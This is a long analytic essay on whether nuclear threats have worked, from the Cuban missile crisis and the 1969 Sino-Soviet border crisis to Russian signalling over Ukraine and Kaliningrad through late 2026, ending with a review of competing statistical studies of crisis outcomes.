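On 22 October 1962 Kennedy demanded the "prompt dismantlement and withdrawal" of the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Over the following week the United States did three things that popular accounts often fail to distinguish. It raised the alert level of its nuclear forces twice, to DEFCON 3 during Kennedy's speech and to DEFCON 2, the second-highest level, on the night of 24 October. It blockaded Cuba and prepared to bomb and invade it. And Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

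News of the US nuclear alert, DEFCON 2, reached Khrushchev too late to explain his first decision to retreat. According to the historians whom Downes and Glaser follow, he had concluded by the morning of 25 October that he could not keep the missiles in Cuba without a war, and he decided to offer to remove them in exchange for a promise not to invade the island. He thought the Americans were about to invade and that a conventional war over Cuba would inevitably become nuclear.

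The alert may have affected Khrushchev's demands over the next two days. On the 25th he still thought he had time to negotiate. When he heard about DEFCON 2, he thought an invasion was close and sent a letter asking only for a promise not to invade Cuba. When the Americans still had not attacked, he decided an invasion was not close and sent a second letter that also asked for the removal of the American missiles in Turkey. Archives rarely contain such direct evidence that a leader changed his demands because his perception of the danger changed.

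Whether to call this *nuclear* coercion is harder to settle. *Threading the Needle* (2025) treats the blockade and the threatened airstrike and invasion as conventional threats made by one nuclear power to another. Downes and Glaser class the crisis as a nuclear success, because the prospect of nuclear war made an invasion so frightening. The two descriptions are compatible, since Khrushchev seems to have feared nuclear war a great deal, but the immediate danger of it came from an army preparing to land in Cuba. A threat to fire missiles over the issue might have frightened him less.

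The same fear led Kennedy to make concessions. He believed that attacking Cuba would lead to a nuclear war, and that the damage to the United States would far outweigh anything at stake on the island. He publicly promised not to invade and privately gave up the Jupiters. Because the second concession was secret, the American victory looked more complete to the public than it was. Downes and Glaser conclude that, in a sense, each leader compelled the other.

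The accidents of that week show that the danger of brinkmanship was real, but they are weaker evidence that it made Khrushchev yield. The stray U-2 flight and the shootdown over Cuba both came on 27 October, two days after he had decided to trade the missiles away. They may have hurried the final settlement on the 28th, but they can't explain his original decision. The false warnings on American radars could not have put any pressure on him, because he didn't know about them.

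### Two attempts in 1969

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao Island, in the river that forms part of the border, and killed about thirty soldiers. The Soviet Union first made nuclear threats to deter further attacks. It then turned to compellence, with the modest demand that China return to border negotiations.

In June Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites. Mao ignored this and in July rejected a proposal for high-level talks. Downes and Glaser think he believed Moscow didn't care much about the border, and Soviet leaders may have weakened the signal by refusing to acknowledge their threats in public.

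In mid-August Soviet diplomats began asking foreign Communist parties and other governments, including the United States, how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear facilities. CIA director Richard Helms briefed reporters about the inquiry on 27 August. That same day the Chinese leadership put Premier Zhou Enlai in charge of a group to organise the evacuation of people and industry from the big cities. The next day it ordered military mobilisation in the border provinces. Mao said that if the party's top leaders stayed together in Beijing, a single atomic bomb might kill them all.

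China then made concessions in stages. Mao agreed to a meeting, and on 11 September Zhou met the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, at Beijing airport. Zhou told him that China would treat a strike on its nuclear facilities as war and fight to the end. China still insisted that, before any talks, Moscow admit that the border rested on "unequal treaties". But Kosygin had never ruled out a strike, and several later signs, some perhaps accidental, convinced the Chinese that one was coming. They tested two nuclear weapons in late September and braced for an attack on 1 October, their national day. On 7 October they dropped the precondition and agreed to talk.

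Mass evacuations and mobilisation orders are better evidence of fear than anything a leader says to an adversary, because they are expensive and disruptive. In a rival explanation, the political scientist Hyun-Binn Cho argues that Romanian diplomats had told China that Nixon wanted better relations, and that this message supported Chinese assessments that talks with Moscow would help bring Washington closer. Downes and Glaser reply that Cho has no direct evidence from Mao or his inner circle, and that Nixon's message does not appear in the Chinese notes of the key meeting with the Romanians. Cho accepts that the August threat had an immediate effect in Beijing. The two motives could have worked together, but the fear is much better documented.

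Six days after China gave way, Nixon began his own nuclear alert. He had written privately to Ho Chi Minh that without a breakthrough in the Vietnam peace talks by 1 November he would resort to "measures of great consequence and force". Ho rebuffed him. From 13 to 30 October American forces suspended training flights, put more bombers on alert and flew nuclear-armed B-52s in circles over the polar ice cap. In keeping with his "madman theory", Nixon hoped to alarm Soviet leaders into pressing North Vietnam to settle.

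Nixon wanted the Soviet Union to notice the alert but not the American public, so he kept it so small that it could look like a bluff. He also did not clearly connect it to a demand, so Soviet leaders had to guess its purpose. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger apparently never considered that Soviet leaders might take it as a warning not to attack China.

The Soviet Union and the United States had sent similar kinds of signal, but China knew that the Soviet Union wanted it to negotiate and could agree without giving up much. Moscow had no clear way to satisfy Nixon, and Hanoi would have had to concede much more than an agreement to talk.

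### How Betts and his critics read the same crises

Betts wrote one of the two books that have most shaped the argument over such cases. He used declassified documents to compare leaders' thinking with what deterrence theory says they should have thought, in crises from the Berlin blockade of 1948 to the Carter Doctrine of 1980. Ohnishi's *Compellence and Nuclear Weapons* summarises Betts's finding as being that threats tended to succeed more often when they came from the side with the stronger nuclear forces, though Betts admitted that firm conclusions were hard to draw.

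Sechser and Fuhrmann are much more sceptical in *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017). They examine 19 crises in which somebody made an explicit or implicit nuclear threat, tied it to a demand and created a real risk of escalation. Nine of these threats plainly failed. In *Brinkmanship Busts* (2017), they found that the targets in these nine cases always doubted the threat to some degree, and sometimes misread or missed the signals. Perkovich (2017), in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, reports that they found none of the ten supposed successes "unequivocal", and often found considerable doubt about whether nuclear weapons gave the threatening state any leverage.

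The Berlin crisis can support both views. In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to accept West Berlin as a demilitarised free city. The Soviet Union moved missiles into East Germany, within range of Britain and France, and sent their warheads the following April. Western intelligence noticed, but according to Ohnishi the news apparently never reached the policymakers it might have frightened. Soviet officials meanwhile signalled that the deadline was flexible, and Khrushchev eventually dropped it. This outcome fits Betts's general view, because the challenger was the weaker nuclear power. Perkovich, following Sechser and Fuhrmann, says the United States succeeded because it was defending an existing arrangement that the Soviet Union wanted to overturn.

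Cuba doesn't settle the matter, because the United States both had far more nuclear weapons and was asking for a return to the situation before the missiles arrived. The second advantage can be disputed. Sechser and Fuhrmann treat the United States as the challenger and the Soviet Union as the target. In *Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020), a debate with Sechser and Fuhrmann about their book, Kyle Beardsley observes that one could just as well start the story before the deployment. On that reading, the Soviet Union was the challenger, and it successfully coerced the United States into removing its missiles from Turkey and leaving Castro alone.

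The Sino-Soviet crisis is a better test of superiority, because China's behaviour changed while the nuclear balance hardly did. The Soviet Union already had an enormous advantage when China attacked in March and when Mao ignored the bombers in June. China yielded only after the August inquiries convinced its leaders that Moscow might strike. Superiority was therefore not enough, but it may still have been necessary, since at Suez the Soviet Union made a more explicit threat without the forces to back it up, and its targets dismissed it.

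Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that the August signal created a credible threat of nuclear attack, but they call the result a "feeble" success, if it was one at all, because China stonewalled once the talks resumed and Moscow made most of the concessions. Downes and Glaser answer that Moscow had demanded only that China negotiate, and that it made no nuclear threats during the talks. Downes and Glaser have the better case on whether Moscow got what it demanded, though Sechser and Fuhrmann are right that it demanded very little.

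Disagreements about definition also affect the overall success rate. Downes and Glaser count only demands to change the status quo that were backed by a nuclear threat, and they find just ten since 1945. They judge that three succeeded: the American threat to Japan after Hiroshima, the one over Cuba and the second Soviet threat to China. The threat to Japan followed actual nuclear use. If that case is excluded, two of the remaining nine threats worked, and both won limited results.

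Downes and Glaser also suggest why the nuclear balance predicts so little. Governments usually know roughly how strong an opponent is when they enter a crisis, so those that a bigger arsenal would deter tend to stay out or leave early. The ones that remain are fairly evenly matched in strength and determination, and the result depends on what each learns about the other during the crisis. The exception is a target that never expected a nuclear crisis. Khrushchev thought he could get his missiles into Cuba and working before anyone noticed, so he had given little weight to American superiority until Kennedy's speech forced him to. This explanation fits the record reasonably well, but Downes and Glaser concede that only one case, presumably the Sino-Soviet one, follows the full path of step-by-step escalation.

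The sceptics are also less absolute than some of their sentences suggest. "Nuclear blackmail does not work," write Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) in *Nuclear Coercion in Myth and Reality*. When the political scientist Dan Reiter asked them in the roundtable whether they meant never or only rarely, they said it could work if the threatening state were weak in conventional forces, if its survival were at stake, or if other countries had stopped punishing nuclear use. They gave the example of Pakistan threatening New Delhi while Indian troops marched on Islamabad. They differ from Downes and Glaser mostly in how often they expect such conditions to arise.

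### What the files leave out

Leaders have strong reasons to misremember their own threats. Harry Truman suggested in his memoirs that threatening to drop the bomb had driven Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946, but Perkovich notes that he never made such a threat. In 1956 Dulles told *Life* magazine that nuclear threats had worked in Korea, Indochina and the Taiwan Strait. Joshua Pollack recounts in Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017) that Dulles acknowledged the real significance of these actions would emerge only when evidence about the other side's decisions became public, but thought success "a pretty fair inference". The Soviet papers have since made that a poor inference for Korea. Perkovich thinks memoirists later played down nuclear threats instead, as the taboo against nuclear use grew stronger. Kissinger left the 1969 alert out of his account, although secrecy rules would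 probably have stopped him from describing it anyway.

Whether a threat worked depends on what the target thought, but historians can usually learn far more from the archives about the government that made the threat. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, Nixon warned Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, to consider what would happen to his country if two nuclear powers confronted each other there. The nearest thing to direct evidence of Sadat's reaction is a Soviet official's second-hand report that he dismissed the American nuclear alert as "cheap blackmail". Even full archives would not settle every disagreement. Ohnishi points out that leaders in a crisis waver between conflicting needs, so historians can find support for different theories in the same papers.

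Scholars also return to the same few crises, often because they were so dangerous or because they seem to have ended in success. Ohnishi chose Cuba and the Sino-Soviet conflict because the comparison needed successes to set beside failures. Choosing cases this way is sensible when looking for conditions that favour success, but it can't show how often threats succeed. Some cases may be hidden if governments gave way before anyone threatened them, leaving no crisis to study. Downes and Glaser doubt that this has happened, because a concession large enough to be worth a nuclear threat would be hard to miss. Governments may also avoid threatening opponents who look determined, which would make nuclear threats appear more effective than they generally are.

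The largest gap concerns deterrence. Downes and Glaser list twenty important episodes that they left out of their count, eleven of them because the threats were deterrent. The eleven include American threats to China over Taiwan in the 1950s and the 1973 alert, which was meant to keep Soviet troops out of Egypt. No Soviet troops intervened, but to credit the alert, a historian would need evidence that Soviet leaders had intended to send them and decided against it because of the alert.

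## What nuclear threats have done since 2017

Governments keep their files on nuclear threats closed for decades, so judgments of recent threats must rely on public statements, leaked intelligence and what each side did next. This evidence seldom shows what a target believed, but there is plenty of it, mostly from Russia's war in Ukraine.

### Invasion and alert

On 24 February 2022, as Russian troops crossed into Ukraine, Putin warned that anyone who interfered would meet consequences "that you have never faced in your history". He named no weapon, but Horovitz and Smetana's *Documentation Nuclear Escalation Dynamics* classes the warning as coercive nuclear signalling because it attached a penalty to a condition Putin had set. According to Perkovich, France's foreign minister countered that Putin must understand that NATO was a nuclear alliance too.

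Three days later Putin ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto a "special regime of combat duty". The phrase matched nothing in Russian doctrine, according to *Russia's Nuclear Signalling Problem* (2026), an article from the Estonian think tank ICDS. Putin drew no red line and did not explain what had changed, so foreign governments had to guess. Perkovich classes the order as an allusion to nuclear weapons combined with a gesture, not as an urgent threat.

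### The autumn of 2022

By September Ukraine was routing Russian forces around Kharkiv and pushing towards Kherson. On the 21st Putin promised to defend Russia's territory with every available weapon and added, "This is not a bluff". Nine days later he declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia, so the promise now seemed to cover land that the Ukrainian army was retaking.

Russian doctrine at the time allowed a nuclear response to conventional attack only if the state's existence was in jeopardy. Podvig (2026), in *The limits of nuclear threats*, thinks that by annexing these regions Russia tried to present their loss as a threat to its existence. He calls the link tenuous because most of the world, including Russia's allies, never recognised the annexation.

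American intelligence agencies told President Biden that there was up to a 50 percent chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if its front lines collapsed and its hold on Crimea came into doubt. Intercepted Russian military communications helped persuade them. In nearly every other episode of the war, Western officials announced that they had seen no preparations for nuclear use. Perkovich has heard vague hints that this time the intelligence included activity around short-range nuclear weapons, but the details are still secret.

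Biden said publicly in October that the risk of "Armageddon" was the highest since the Cuban missile crisis. Other warnings were private. In his 2024 book *War*, the journalist Bob Woodward describes a call in which the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, told his Russian counterpart that the United States knew Russia was considering using nuclear weapons. Austin added that if Russia used them, the United States would reconsider the limits it had placed on its own role in the war. *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons* notes that official confirmation of the scare came piecemeal, through a CIA director's remark, Woodward's book and later studies, and that the public hardly noticed.

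On 27 October Putin said Russia had no need to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. In November his army left the city of Kherson, which he had declared Russian six weeks earlier. He may have decided against a nuclear strike because of the American warnings or the objections of China and India, or because it would have gained him little on the battlefield. He may also never have meant to order one. Podvig writes that nobody knows whether Russia was considering it. The fact that Russia didn't use nuclear weapons doesn't show that the American estimate was too high, because the estimate applied to a collapse that threatened Crimea, and Russia withdrew from Kherson in good order.

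### Belarus, the new doctrine and the missile tests

In March 2023 Putin announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, and in June he said the first had arrived. The military gain was small, because Russia already kept nuclear-capable Iskander missiles in Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania. But the deployment gave Russia a new way to cause alarm. Russian crews could take warheads out of storage in Belarus and mount them on missiles, which Perkovich gives as an example of a real preparation for nuclear use.

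Russian threats rose again in September 2024, while Western governments debated whether to let Ukraine fire their long-range missiles into Russia. A threat index described in the Kyiv Post recorded 11 threatening statements that month, most of them nuclear or military. In November Biden allowed Ukraine to use ATACMS, an American ballistic missile, for such strikes. On November 19 Russia published a revised nuclear policy, and Ukraine fired ATACMS into Russia the same day.

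In the new text, "a critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity replaced a threat to the state's existence as a ground for nuclear use. The text extended the same protection to Belarus. Reliable information that aircraft, cruise missiles or drones were crossing the border in large numbers also became a possible trigger. Ukraine was already sending large numbers of drones into Russia, so read literally, the text allowed nuclear use in response to attacks that were happening regularly. Two days later Russia fired the Oreshnik, a new nuclear-capable missile, at the city of Dnipro without a nuclear warhead. Ukraine kept firing Western missiles into Russia.

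Baev (2025), in *Putin returns to brinksmanship after new US sanctions*, reports that Putin gave up nuclear brinkmanship for about half a year in 2025, while he hoped for a personal rapport with Donald Trump. Whether nuclear threats stopped in those months depends on whether military exercises count as threats. Schneider (2025), in *The Zapad-2025 Theater Military Exercise*, treats that September's exercise, which included nuclear-capable bombers and missile launches from Belarus to the Arctic, as intimidation.

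If there was a truce, it ended in October, when Trump cancelled a summit in Budapest and imposed sanctions on Russia's largest oil companies. On 26 October, Putin announced a successful test of the Burevestnik, a nuclear-propelled cruise missile. Jamestown Foundation's *Nuclear Means Come to Front of Putin’s Long-War Strategy* interprets the announcement as an attempt to revive the summit, and says that Trump appeared to shrug it off. No summit followed, and days later Trump ordered American nuclear testing to restart "on an equal basis" with other countries. Washington Examiner's *Putin’s touting of weapons tests is his latest ‘strategic PR message’* called the order vague. The Kremlin responded to the order by saying that it would break the testing moratorium if another country did.

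In January 2026 Russia fired another Oreshnik missile, this time at Lviv, near the Polish border. Ryvkin (2026), in *Putin's Explosive Message to Trump*, points out that only the Strategic Rocket Forces, which also operate Russia's land-based nuclear missiles, can launch an Oreshnik. He considers the strike mainly a political message.

### Kaliningrad and the threats of late 2026

At the end of September 2026, Russia sent NATO a diplomatic note accusing it of preparing an air and naval blockade of Kaliningrad. Russia warned that it would use its entire arsenal if NATO tried to cut the territory off. Outlook India's *Putin’s NATO Warning* reports that NATO had announced no such plan and rejected the accusation.

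On 1 October Putin told a conference in Moscow that a direct attack on Russian territory would "inevitably and immediately" raise the question of using every weapon Russia had, according to The Straits Times' *World living through a dangerous moment, says Putin*. He also insisted that the note did not mention nuclear weapons, VOA's *Russia's Putin reiterates nuclear threat against NATO* reported. Perkovich had written months earlier that Putin habitually hints at something menacing while keeping lawyerly grounds to deny it.

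European officials disagreed about how seriously to take the note. In Newsbeast's *Το Κρεμλίνο απειλεί με χρήση πυρηνικών όπλων τους «θερμοκέφαλους» Ευρωπαίους* (2026), a senior defence official calls it serious because Russia had not threatened Europe in this way since the Cold War, while a NATO diplomat calls it one more attempt to frighten Europeans out of supporting Ukraine. Brookings' *Why Putin is again rattling the nuclear saber* (2026) is closer to the diplomat's view, arguing that Putin doesn't want a nuclear war but raises the threat of one to bully and coerce.

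In mid-November Ukraine crippled a bridge linking Crimea to Russia. Yan Gagin, a Russian military commentator, called for a nuclear response, according to Lenta.ru's *Атака на Крымский мост* (2026), but he has no say in whether Russia uses nuclear weapons. On November 19th Putin joined Trump and Xi Jinping in declaring that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) records no arms-control commitments accompanying the declaration.

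Four days later Dmitry Medvedev, the former president who is now deputy head of Russia's Security Council, argued in a Moscow law journal that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia could consider a nuclear strike. Sanders (2026), in *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*, adds that Medvedev holds little direct power. Medvedev said Russia had held back because it saw no "direct necessity", and that Putin would decide, according to Indian Defense News' *Russian Leader Medvedev Warns of Possible Nuclear Strike* (2026). By saying that the line had already been crossed without a strike, Medvedev conceded that crossing it doesn't trigger one. He also treated Russia's doctrine as permission to strike when it chooses, rather than a promise to strike once the line is crossed.

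That same week Trump's envoy Jared Kushner said that Putin had assured American negotiators he did not intend to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. UNN's *The Kremlin has once again started talking about nuclear weapons* (2026) reported this alongside a new statement by Putin's spokesman, who called Russia's nuclear forces a reliable guarantee of security in a very hostile environment. Moscow could have reason both to reassure Washington in private and to alarm European voters in public, since it can gain different things from each.

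### What the counts measure

Several groups have tried to count nuclear threats, and their totals differ because they include different things. Voice of America's total of 135 covers only Russian threats. Horovitz and Smetana logged more than 400 statements and actions from autumn 2021 to January 2025, including Western ones and attempts to reduce tensions. *The Long Shadow*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on nearly 450 items, including policy announcements.

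Peace Research Center Prague's *Chronological tracing of nuclear signalling between Russia and NATO during Ukraine war* (2025) summarises the results of the same coding project. Most Russian signals were warnings that the war might get out of control, with no stated intention to use a nuclear weapon. Horovitz and Smetana compare these warnings with Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance". Western governments mostly tried to deter Russian nuclear use, defend the norm against it and reduce tensions, and they largely avoided making nuclear threats of their own.

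CSIS found that Russian officials stepped up their threats after battlefield setbacks and sometimes softened them under outside pressure. This timing makes it hard to measure what the threats achieved. If Russia threatens most when its position is getting worse or the West is about to send new weapons, threats and new weapons will appear together in the data even if each threat made the West a little more hesitant. Horovitz and Smetana also warn that their coding involves judgement and leaves out private messages that journalists never uncovered, and private messages may have mattered more than public ones in October 2022.

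### Keeping NATO out

If Russia's threats worked at all, they worked best at keeping NATO forces out of the fighting. SWP (2022), the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, found that most Russian nuclear rhetoric from February to September 2022 served this purpose. It described direct intervention as a line the West "neither crossed, nor questioned". Biden spoke of avoiding a third world war. In February 2024, French President Emmanuel Macron questioned the line by refusing to rule out sending troops, but Germany and the United States rejected the idea within days. A Carnegie Endowment study of European security concludes from the war that nuclear weapons "remain the ultimate deterrent".

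But Biden had said in December 2021, more than two months before Putin's invasion speech, that sending American troops to defend Ukraine was not on the table, so the speech can't have persuaded him to keep them out. Ukraine was not an ally, and few NATO governments wanted to fight Russia with or without nuclear weapons. The most plausible explanation involving nuclear weapons is that Russia's possession of them had already made intervention unattractive, and that the speeches added little. Russia was deterred too. It did not bomb the depots in Poland through which Western arms reached Ukraine, although it had strong military reasons to.

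### Delaying weapons

The effect on weapons supplies is easier to see because Western officials talked about it. In March 2022 the United States declined to pass Poland's MiG-29 fighters on to Ukraine, and it refused to send ATACMS missiles that year. Jamestown Foundation's *Russia’s Managed Escalation in Ukraine* attributes both decisions to fear of escalation, though it calls the worry that Ukraine would fly the jets to Moscow far-fetched. Ukraine received its first ATACMS in October 2023 and permission to fire them into Russia about a year later.

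ICDS thinks nuclear fears contributed to Western caution in 2022 but had faded by 2024. Desyatnikov (2026) agrees in *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* that the threats constrained Biden's military aid, but argues that they have since lost most of their influence on Western policy. Podvig denies that nuclear weapons proved an effective tool of coercion at all.

They disagree partly about what would count as success. Russia wanted the West to stop arming Ukraine, and by that standard it failed, since the West eventually sent tanks, fighter jets and long-range missiles. But a two-year delay can matter a great deal in a war, and Russian forces used the time to dig in. Nuclear threats probably caused some of the delay, but nobody has shown how much. American officials also cited small stocks of ATACMS missiles, and some worried about non-nuclear Russian retaliation against NATO. Training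 pilots takes months in any case.

### Ukraine's own choices

Ukraine conceded least, though it was the country most likely to be hit. It kept advancing after the annexation, attacked Crimea repeatedly and sent troops into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. The critical-risk formula may explain this resistance, because a government that expects surrender to destroy its state has nearly as much to lose by conceding as by resisting. It may therefore reasonably resist even when it thinks a nuclear strike is quite likely.

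Moscow could still restrain Ukraine through its suppliers. Until November 2024, Washington forbade Ukraine to fire American long-range missiles into Russia. According to *Кремль використовує ядерну риторику, щоб змусити Захід зупинити українські удари* (2026), the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, reads Medvedev's 2026 article as an attempt by Moscow to get Western governments to make Ukraine stop its drone and missile strikes. Bracken (2017) had predicted something like this in *Blackmail Under a Nuclear Umbrella*, where he argued that great powers often end wars by pressing their own allies, and that nuclear weapons make them more likely to do so. Ukraine was still attacking in November 2026, so this pressure had not worked either, or not enough.

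### Korea, South Asia and Iran

Bracken also distinguishes nuclear blackmail, an explicit threat of nuclear attack to force a concession, from blackmail in a nuclear context, where everyone is thinking about the weapons without mentioning them. Most of the other recent cases are the second kind.

In August 2017 Trump warned that North Korean threats would meet "fire and fury like the world has never seen". North Korea answered that it was studying a missile strike around the American territory of Guam. Kim Jong Un put off the plan a week later, which might count as a small success for Trump. But in September North Korea tested what it called a hydrogen bomb, and in November it launched its longest-range missile yet. Kim met Trump in June 2018 and kept his arsenal. Trump could say that fear had made Kim negotiate, but Kim had already announced that his nuclear force was complete, so he may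 have come because he felt safe.

In May 2025 India bombed targets in Pakistan after a massacre of tourists in Kashmir, and the two countries fought for four days. Trump claimed to have stopped a nuclear conflict, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said India would no longer tolerate "nuclear blackmail". But Perkovich cites studies by Indian and Pakistani analysts who found that neither side made a nuclear threat or thought the other had made one. Modi was objecting to Pakistan's possession of nuclear weapons, which in his view had for years protected militants from Indian retaliation. If so, the weapons protected them less in 2025, although fear of escalation may have helped to keep the fighting short.

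On 1 August 2025 Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "appropriate regions" after Medvedev alluded online to the Soviet system for automatic retaliation. Trump did not say whether the submarines carried nuclear weapons or only ran on nuclear power. The Kremlin replied that American submarines were always on patrol. Submarines patrol out of sight, so an outsider couldn't tell whether any had moved. At the time, Trump was pressing Putin for a cease-fire in Ukraine. The two met in Alaska two weeks later, but the summit did not produce a cease-fire.

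In its 2026 war with Iran, the United States renounced the nuclear threat. Asked at the end of August about using a nuclear weapon, Trump said that Iran was already defeated and called it a "stupid question", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump dismisses possibility of using nuclear weapon against Iran*. The next day he threatened in effect to destroy the country. Raw Story's *Panic as nukes feared to be ‘on the table now’* (2026) reported that one analyst took this to mean nuclear weapons were "on the table now", but Trump's own denial leaves little reason to agree. He again ruled out nuclear weapons in a later interview but left open the use of a ten-tonne conventional bomb, according to Newsbomb's *Τραμπ*. By mid-November the two sides had settled into rival blockades around the Strait of Hormuz, according to Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026).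 Iran had not given in to a far stronger nuclear power, but because Trump had disclaimed nuclear use, the war provides little evidence about whether a nuclear threat would have worked.

### Whether unfulfilled threats wear out

Nobody can know whether American troops or missiles would have reached Ukraine sooner if Putin had not made his threats in 2022. Kaliningrad is a clearer example of the same problem. NATO has not blockaded the territory, and Moscow can claim that its note prevented a blockade, but NATO says it never planned one.

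Threats can deter less when they are repeated and nothing follows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Western government initially sees a 20 percent chance that Russia is serious. A serious Russia would strike 30 percent of the time when the West crossed one of its lines, and a bluffing Russia never would. The first crossing then carries a 6 percent risk of a strike. After five crossings without a strike, the government should put the chance that Russia is serious at about 4 percent and the risk from a sixth crossing at about 1.2 percent. If its critical risk is 2 percent, Russia's threat would have deterred the first crossing but would not deter the sixth.

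ICDS describes much the same process when it calls ambiguity "a wasting asset". Western governments became less afraid as Ukraine hit Crimea and then Russia itself without the consequences Moscow had threatened. Repeated threats also drew less attention, so Moscow needed ever more dramatic ones to get the same reaction. The Kaliningrad note, which mentioned possible strikes on decision-making centres in NATO countries, may be an example.

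But a government that won't accept more than a 2 percent risk would never cross the first line, so it would never learn that Russia was bluffing. Western governments avoided this problem by starting with steps that looked fairly safe and gradually taking larger ones. They have therefore tested the lines they thought Russia cared least about. They have learned that Russia won't use nuclear weapons over a shipment of tanks, but much less about what it would do if NATO troops entered the war. The threats may still be deterring Western governments from sending troops.

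A bluff over one issue also doesn't prove that a threat over another is a bluff. CSIS expects the risk of nuclear use to rise if Russia suffers major setbacks, and ICDS fears that Russia's opponents will be tempted to test it further if its threats are discredited. Perkovich worries that after 134 false alarms, people may ignore the next real one. American intelligence thought in 2022 that the real one would come over Crimea. Russia has not yet faced losing Crimea, but in November 2026 Ukraine wrecked one of the bridges that supply it.

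## What statistical studies of crises show

Nobody can observe how the war in Ukraine would have gone if Russia had no nuclear weapons, so researchers compare the outcomes of many disputes, some involving nuclear-armed states and some not. In January 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two such studies that seem to contradict each other. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, found that states with nuclear weapons are no better than other states at making compellent threats work. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, found that when nuclear powers confront each other, the one with the larger arsenal is more likely to win.

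### Counting threats

Sechser had already built the dataset that he and Fuhrmann used. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) lists 210 occasions on which one state demanded that another change something material and threatened, in words or by moving troops, to use force if it refused. The rules exclude some well-known warnings, such as the one China's premier, Zhou Enlai, gave the United States in 1950 not to cross the 38th parallel into North Korea. American troops had not yet crossed it, so there was nothing to reverse. The dataset also excludes threats between states already at war, such as the American threat to Japan in 1945.

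Some threats came from several states at once, so the 210 episodes contain 242 pairs of one challenger and one target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in about 50 of these pairs. *Standoffs*, the statistical chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's 2017 book, counts a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force.

| Comparison | Challenger with the nuclear attribute | Comparison group |
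|---|---|---|
| Raw rate: challenger has nuclear weapons | 20% | 32% |
| Raw rate: challenger has them and target does not | 16% | 33% |
| Model estimate: challenger has nuclear weapons | 29% | 41% |
| Model estimate: same, against non-nuclear targets only | 24% | 40% |

The model estimates control for factors including the balance of conventional power, the two countries' history of conflict, whether the dispute was over territory or leadership, and whether the challenger made a show of force. The 12-point gap between 29 and 41 percent could easily be chance, so Sechser and Fuhrmann conclude that nuclear weapons make no difference, rather than that they make threats less effective. They got much the same result when they measured arsenals by the number of warheads, by which side had more, and by the ratio and the difference between the two sides' totals. The result also held when they dropped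 all threats before 1945, and when they counted threats as successful despite partial compliance or the use of force that killed fewer than 100 people on the target's side.

Few of these threats were nuclear. When the United States threatened Serbia over Kosovo, no senior American official is known to have suggested using nuclear weapons. Of the threats that succeeded, only those over Suez and Cuba implied a nuclear attack. The 20 percent figure therefore measures how often threats by nuclear-armed states succeeded, whether or not those threats involved nuclear weapons.

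Dan Reiter objects to Sechser and Fuhrmann's analysis because there are so few overt nuclear threats that the record is very limited. Robert Trager adds that when drivers follow a traffic officer's directions, the gun in her holster probably has little to do with it. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that they are testing theories in which possession alone gives a state leverage, and that hundreds of cases bear on those theories. Their reply is fair, since some supporters of these theories do say that the weapons help even when nobody mentions them. But the large sample therefore tests the effect of possession, and the evidence on explicit nuclear threats still comes from the case studies.

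### Counting crises

Kroenig studies crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. His 52 observations cover only 26 confrontations, because he counts each confrontation once from each state's side. A state succeeds if it achieves its basic goals in the crisis, whether or not anyone made a threat. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of Kroenig's 2018 book that also analyses 52 cases, estimates that the superior state is more than ten times as likely as the inferior one to achieve those goals.

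He explains the effect by arguing that the superior state can run more risk. In the worked example earlier, this gave the superior state only a small edge, which could still decide a contest between otherwise evenly matched sides. But the stakes in real crises are often unequal, so a tenfold effect is surprisingly large for this mechanism. Some of it may reflect other advantages that superior states tend to have.

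Charles Glaser makes a related objection in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's 2018 book. Kroenig's argument rests partly on comparing how many warheads each side could launch, how many cities they would destroy and how many people would die. Glaser thinks this doesn't overturn the older view that superiority means little once both countries can destroy each other. A leader about to lose every large city may take little comfort in the enemy losing even more people. *Survivability Not Superiority*, by Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, also revisits Kroenig's question, and its title emphasizes an arsenal's ability to survive an attack instead of its superiority.

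Governments do behave as if the nuclear balance matters. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* cites research showing that states have repeatedly tried to cancel out a rival's nuclear advantage and to make the rival's forces easier to destroy. They may be wrong about how much this helps them in a crisis, or they may do it to prepare for a possible war.

Before Kroenig found an advantage, Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal had argued in *Winning with the Bomb* (2009) that nuclear weapons help states succeed in confrontations even when nobody uses them. They compared nuclear with non-nuclear states, so their result concerns possession. Sechser and Fuhrmann tested both possession and superiority and found no advantage from either. The disagreement therefore can't be only about whether having nuclear weapons is enough or a state needs more of them than its opponent. Much of it probably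 comes from differences in what each side counted.

### Why the counts disagree

Beardsley and Asal, like Kroenig, used the International Crisis Behavior dataset, which researchers built to study crises in general. According to *Standoffs*, about 85 percent of its observations contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers flew into the Congo on American aircraft and rescued hundreds of hostages from rebels. The dataset records this as a victory for the United States and a defeat for the Soviet Union, because Moscow had denounced the operation. A statistical model then counts the episode as one nuclear power beating another, even though Washington had not threatened the Soviet Union and Moscow had not conceded anything.

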